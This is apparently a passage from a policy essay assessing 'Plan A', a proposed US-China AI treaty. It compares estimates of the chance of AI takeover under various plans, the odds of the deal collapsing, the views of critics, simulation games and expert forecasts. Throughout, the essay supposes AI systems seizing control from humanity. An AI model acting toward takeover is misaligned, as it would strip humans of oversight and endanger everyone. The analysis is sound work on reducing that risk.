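By the table's estimates, Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25 percent in a race to 72 percent, a gain of 47 percentage points. But the authors do not regard a race as certain. If the plans other than A are weighted by the midpoints of their ranges in the last column, the average chance of avoiding a takeover without a deal is about 35 percent. Plan A improves on that average by about 37 points, and on domestic regulation alone by 27. On the authors' figures, using a race as the baseline therefore considerably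 overstates the deal's value.

Kokotajlo now seems to favor a better baseline. He told Lawfare that he may regret writing a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He thinks serious American regulation is easier to achieve than a treaty and would make one more likely. In August 2026 the project published tentative proposals for such regulation, including a limit on which models companies may use to automate AI research. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also argues that slowing American companies would slow China, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If he is right, domestic rules would provide part of the benefit that the scenario attributes to the treaty.

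The same figures can help people decide what to campaign for. Moving one percentage point of probability from a race to Plan A reduces the chance of takeover by 0.47 points, compared with 0.20 for moving it from a race to domestic regulation. Campaigning for regulation is therefore a better use of effort if it can shift more than about 2.4 times as much probability as campaigning for Plan A. Nobody has measured that ratio, but the experience of California and New York suggests that legislatures can pass AI laws, though much weaker ones than Lifland has in mind.

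According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If this figure and Lifland's 72 percent describe the same attempts, deals that survived would account for only 52 of the 72 points, even if every one of them prevented a takeover. The other 20 points would have to come from the 48 percent of deals that failed, so at least about 42 percent of failed deals would still end without a takeover.

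That is better than the 25 percent for a race. On these estimates, a broken deal leaves the world safer than no deal would, so by the break-even calculation for treaties that may collapse, such a deal is worth attempting however likely it is to collapse. A broken deal might be better or worse than the 45 percent for domestic regulation.

The outcome of a failed deal depends on what happens to the chips. Kokotajlo worries that if a deal broke down after several years, developers would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and AI development would go faster than if nobody had paused. In the scenario, governments prevent this by destroying the data centers they built during the deal. They would have to do so quickly, at enormous cost, and possibly on ambiguous evidence. An unusual training run may be harder to judge than a missile on radar. Officials might argue for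 weeks about whether it broke the rules, and that delay could make a failed deal turn out worse than a race.

### Ryan Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, compared similar plans in October 2025 (Greenblatt, 2025). Plan A gives researchers about ten years to work on safety, with strong international cooperation. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C relies on a company with a lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works on safety with little support, and under Plan E, almost nobody works on safety. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

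Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, as the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* notes, so his numbers are not an independent check on the project's. Comparing his estimates with others' shows how much people with similar assumptions can disagree. Hamamoto reports that for the scenario's version of Plan C, Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at about 20 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50 percent, and Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen at about 70 percent. Under Plan D, the estimates range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo).

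In 2026 the authors' individual estimates of the takeover risk under Plan A ranged from 19 to 30 percent, compared with the 7 percent Greenblatt gave in 2025. Part of the gap may be because Lifland's comparison covers attempts of varying quality. If so, the gap shows how much safer a plan looks when an analyst imagines governments carrying it out well.

### Whether the plan assumes the politics it needs

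Friedman, who writes a newsletter, accepts that the authors call their scenario a recommendation, but objects that they also present it as a stress test. He argues that a test of a policy cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. Even if Washington and Beijing both fear uncontrolled AI, he says, they would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military-linked facilities and who sets the limits on AI capability.

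In his view, the terms that would attract China are most likely to repel the United States. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up. China would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment. Inspections can show whether a government is keeping its promises, but they cannot create terms that both sides prefer to no deal.

China's recent refusal of most H200s supports part of this argument, since it suggests that China values self-reliance more than the fastest route to better AI. But the Chinese government does not yet share the authors' fears, and the scenario is about what it might do once it does. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still refuse a deal that exposed their military programs and weakened the Communist Party's control.

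He also questions whether either state could carry out the plan. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private owners to cooperate, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies quickly but is badly suited to independent audits and open records. Friedman says that in Plan A, each country has the strengths of both. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections as not started or behind schedule, yet the scenario moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Canada and Mongolia, which would host the vulnerable data centers, might also refuse.

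In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi gives the usual defense that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them. This is true, but other proposals that looked impossible, such as the Baruch Plan, did prove impossible. A better defense is that Plan A already allows for these obstacles by giving the deal at most a 15 percent chance. Friedman's criticism is a reason to keep that number low. It changes the estimate of what the deal would achieve if governments made it only where he shows that they would probably agree to a weaker version.

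He would instead start with narrow, reversible steps, such as advance notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centers, and shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, in return for some relief from export controls. This is a more believable treaty than Plan A, but he does not estimate how much danger it would remove or whether it would work fast enough if superintelligence were a few years away.

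Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of the plan, made a related complaint in his essay "Selective Optimism". As Zvi summarizes it, Ngo considers Plan A an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. He also doubts the framing of a race with China, expects AI to change the economy more slowly, and would hand power to AI systems more gradually. Larsen pointed him to a supplement that sorts the scenario's assumptions into hopeful and realistic ones.

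The supplement helps a careful reader, but readers of the story can still credit the deal with benefits that have other causes. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and a yearly payment to every American adult reaches about $1 million by 2035. Most of that wealth follows from the authors' forecast of what AI can do, and some of it might arrive without a treaty. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario includes such growth. If he is right, both the benefits of the deal and the dangers of the race may be smaller than the authors think, because their estimates of both depend on the same expectations about AI.

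### What the critics would do instead

Alexander ends his introduction by asking opponents what they expect the government to do once a crisis is obvious, and whether that would serve their interests better. This is a fair question, and Demsetz put the same one to critics of the market. A critic can reasonably prefer a series of smaller measures to another grand plan, as long as they say what those measures would probably achieve.

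Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections. Among other things, he thinks that detailed stories make disputed assumptions look coherent, that Plan A would give governments tools for repression, and that its account of Chinese politics is naive. He prefers the trial and error that societies have always relied on, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons.

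In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's team answered that Plan A allows ten more years of trial and error than the alternatives, which might give researchers only a few months to correct mistakes. They said that the US government can already block models and compel companies to act, but that the plan would let the public see how officials use that power. They concluded that Krier "in practice" favors something like Plan D.

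That conclusion is unfair to Krier. He named safety cases, outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities as work already under way, and accepted that careful regulation can be desirable. His position is closer to the ordinary no-treaty baseline than to a race with almost no spending on safety. Some commenters on the response also complained that it was too angry and treated disagreements as misrepresentations.

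Krier's own case is also incomplete, because he does not explain what would happen if AI systems improved as quickly as the authors expect. Trial and error works when people survive their errors and have time to learn from them. He thinks a sudden leap is unlikely, but the authors expect a smooth acceleration lasting months or years, not a leap. Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the acceleration would take, and neither side can settle that by describing the other's plan.

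Zvi accuses another critic, the technology writer Ramez Naam, of comparing Plan A with a race in which nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam had called the plan's restrictions on computing and research "profoundly authoritarian" despite their good intentions. If Zvi describes him correctly, Naam is judging a flawed treaty against an idealized market. But Naam based his optimism on the argument that each increase in computing power improves AI by less than the one before, which would make a runaway acceleration improbable. That is a forecast of a mild future, and it could be wrong without being an example of the nirvana fallacy.

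Nate Soares of MIRI criticizes the plan from the opposite direction. He doubts it would work as written, because people using AI systems to work on safety would probably reach wrong answers and press ahead. He still thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop altogether. This is an unusual argument for a treaty, because most of the treaty's value would come from the halt that replaced it.

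### Simulation games

A scenario's writers decide what every government does, but in a simulation game the players decide, and they can surprise the designers. The best-known series is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as leaders of governments and AI companies, and facilitators judge the results of their moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years.

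Players in these games repeatedly reached international agreements, but often had trouble maintaining them. Races were destabilizing, and the facilitators came to see cooperation between countries as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Cyberattacks mattered a lot because a team that fell behind could try to steal what its rivals had built. Unexpected crises sometimes changed a game's direction.

The finding that cooperation prevents catastrophe is weak evidence about the real world, because it results partly from the games' rules. If designers decide that hurried development is dangerous, teams that hurry will tend to do badly. The finding that players reach agreements and then struggle to keep them is stronger evidence, since nobody required them to do either. But a player who promises to share technology with China does not have to persuade Congress, and a game that ends the same day cannot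 test whether an agreement would survive an election.

Who plays also matters. People who volunteer for a day-long exercise about transformative AI probably take the idea more seriously than most politicians do. They may cooperate more readily because they already fear the result of a race, or compete harder because they expect the winner to gain everything. The facilitators reported recurring patterns from the 43 games without a controlled comparison, so the games cannot show how often real governments would cooperate. Organizers could learn more by running the same game with serving officials, military officers and AI researchers and comparing what they do.

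Games and scenarios are not fully independent sources of evidence. *AI 2027* says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario. Such exercises can expose a plan that no sensible opponent would accept, but if the same people design the games and write the scenarios, both may contain the same mistake.

### Forecasts

The 3 to 15 percent forecast for a US-China agreement comes from people who want one. That could make them too hopeful, though a low estimate also protects them from seeming naive. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies called for governments to be able to slow development. However, the US-China dialogue has not yet produced a limit on training.

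Forecasting platforms and expert panels can draw on people with no stake in the plan, but their answers are useful only if the question defines exactly what counts as an agreement. A question about whether the two countries will "reach an agreement on AI" could resolve as yes because of their incident channel alone, whereas Plan A requires data center inspections and a joint halt to training. A forecaster could sensibly put the chance of any agreement on AI at 90 percent and the chance of Plan A at 3 percent. An advocate who quoted the 90 percent in support of Plan A would be citing a forecast of a much weaker deal.

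Panels have produced better evidence on how much people disagree about the danger a treaty is meant to reduce. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about that danger to debate it at length. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on other subjects, put it at 0.12 percent. Even a perfect treaty could therefore reduce the risk by at most 20 percentage points on the first group's estimate and 0.12 points on the second's. If the same treaty raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship by one percentage point, the first group might accept it, but the second should not.

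Lifland's table relies almost entirely on the worried group's assumptions. The scenario assumes that AI could fully automate AI research by about 2030 if nobody intervened, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as saying that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo". People who expect superintelligence much later, or never, can accept every step of the reasoning and still reject the deal, because they would bear its burdens now for protection they may not need.

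Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said he did not know which of these worlds he lives in. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Skeptics who expect none of these events could sign, as could worried people who expect several. Zvi liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honor the agreement, since developers have ignored earlier warning signs. AI companies have already weakened their promises to pause, so legislators would probably have to write the triggers into law before any occurred. A trigger such as mass unemployment might also come too late, because in the scenario's race, AI advances from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.
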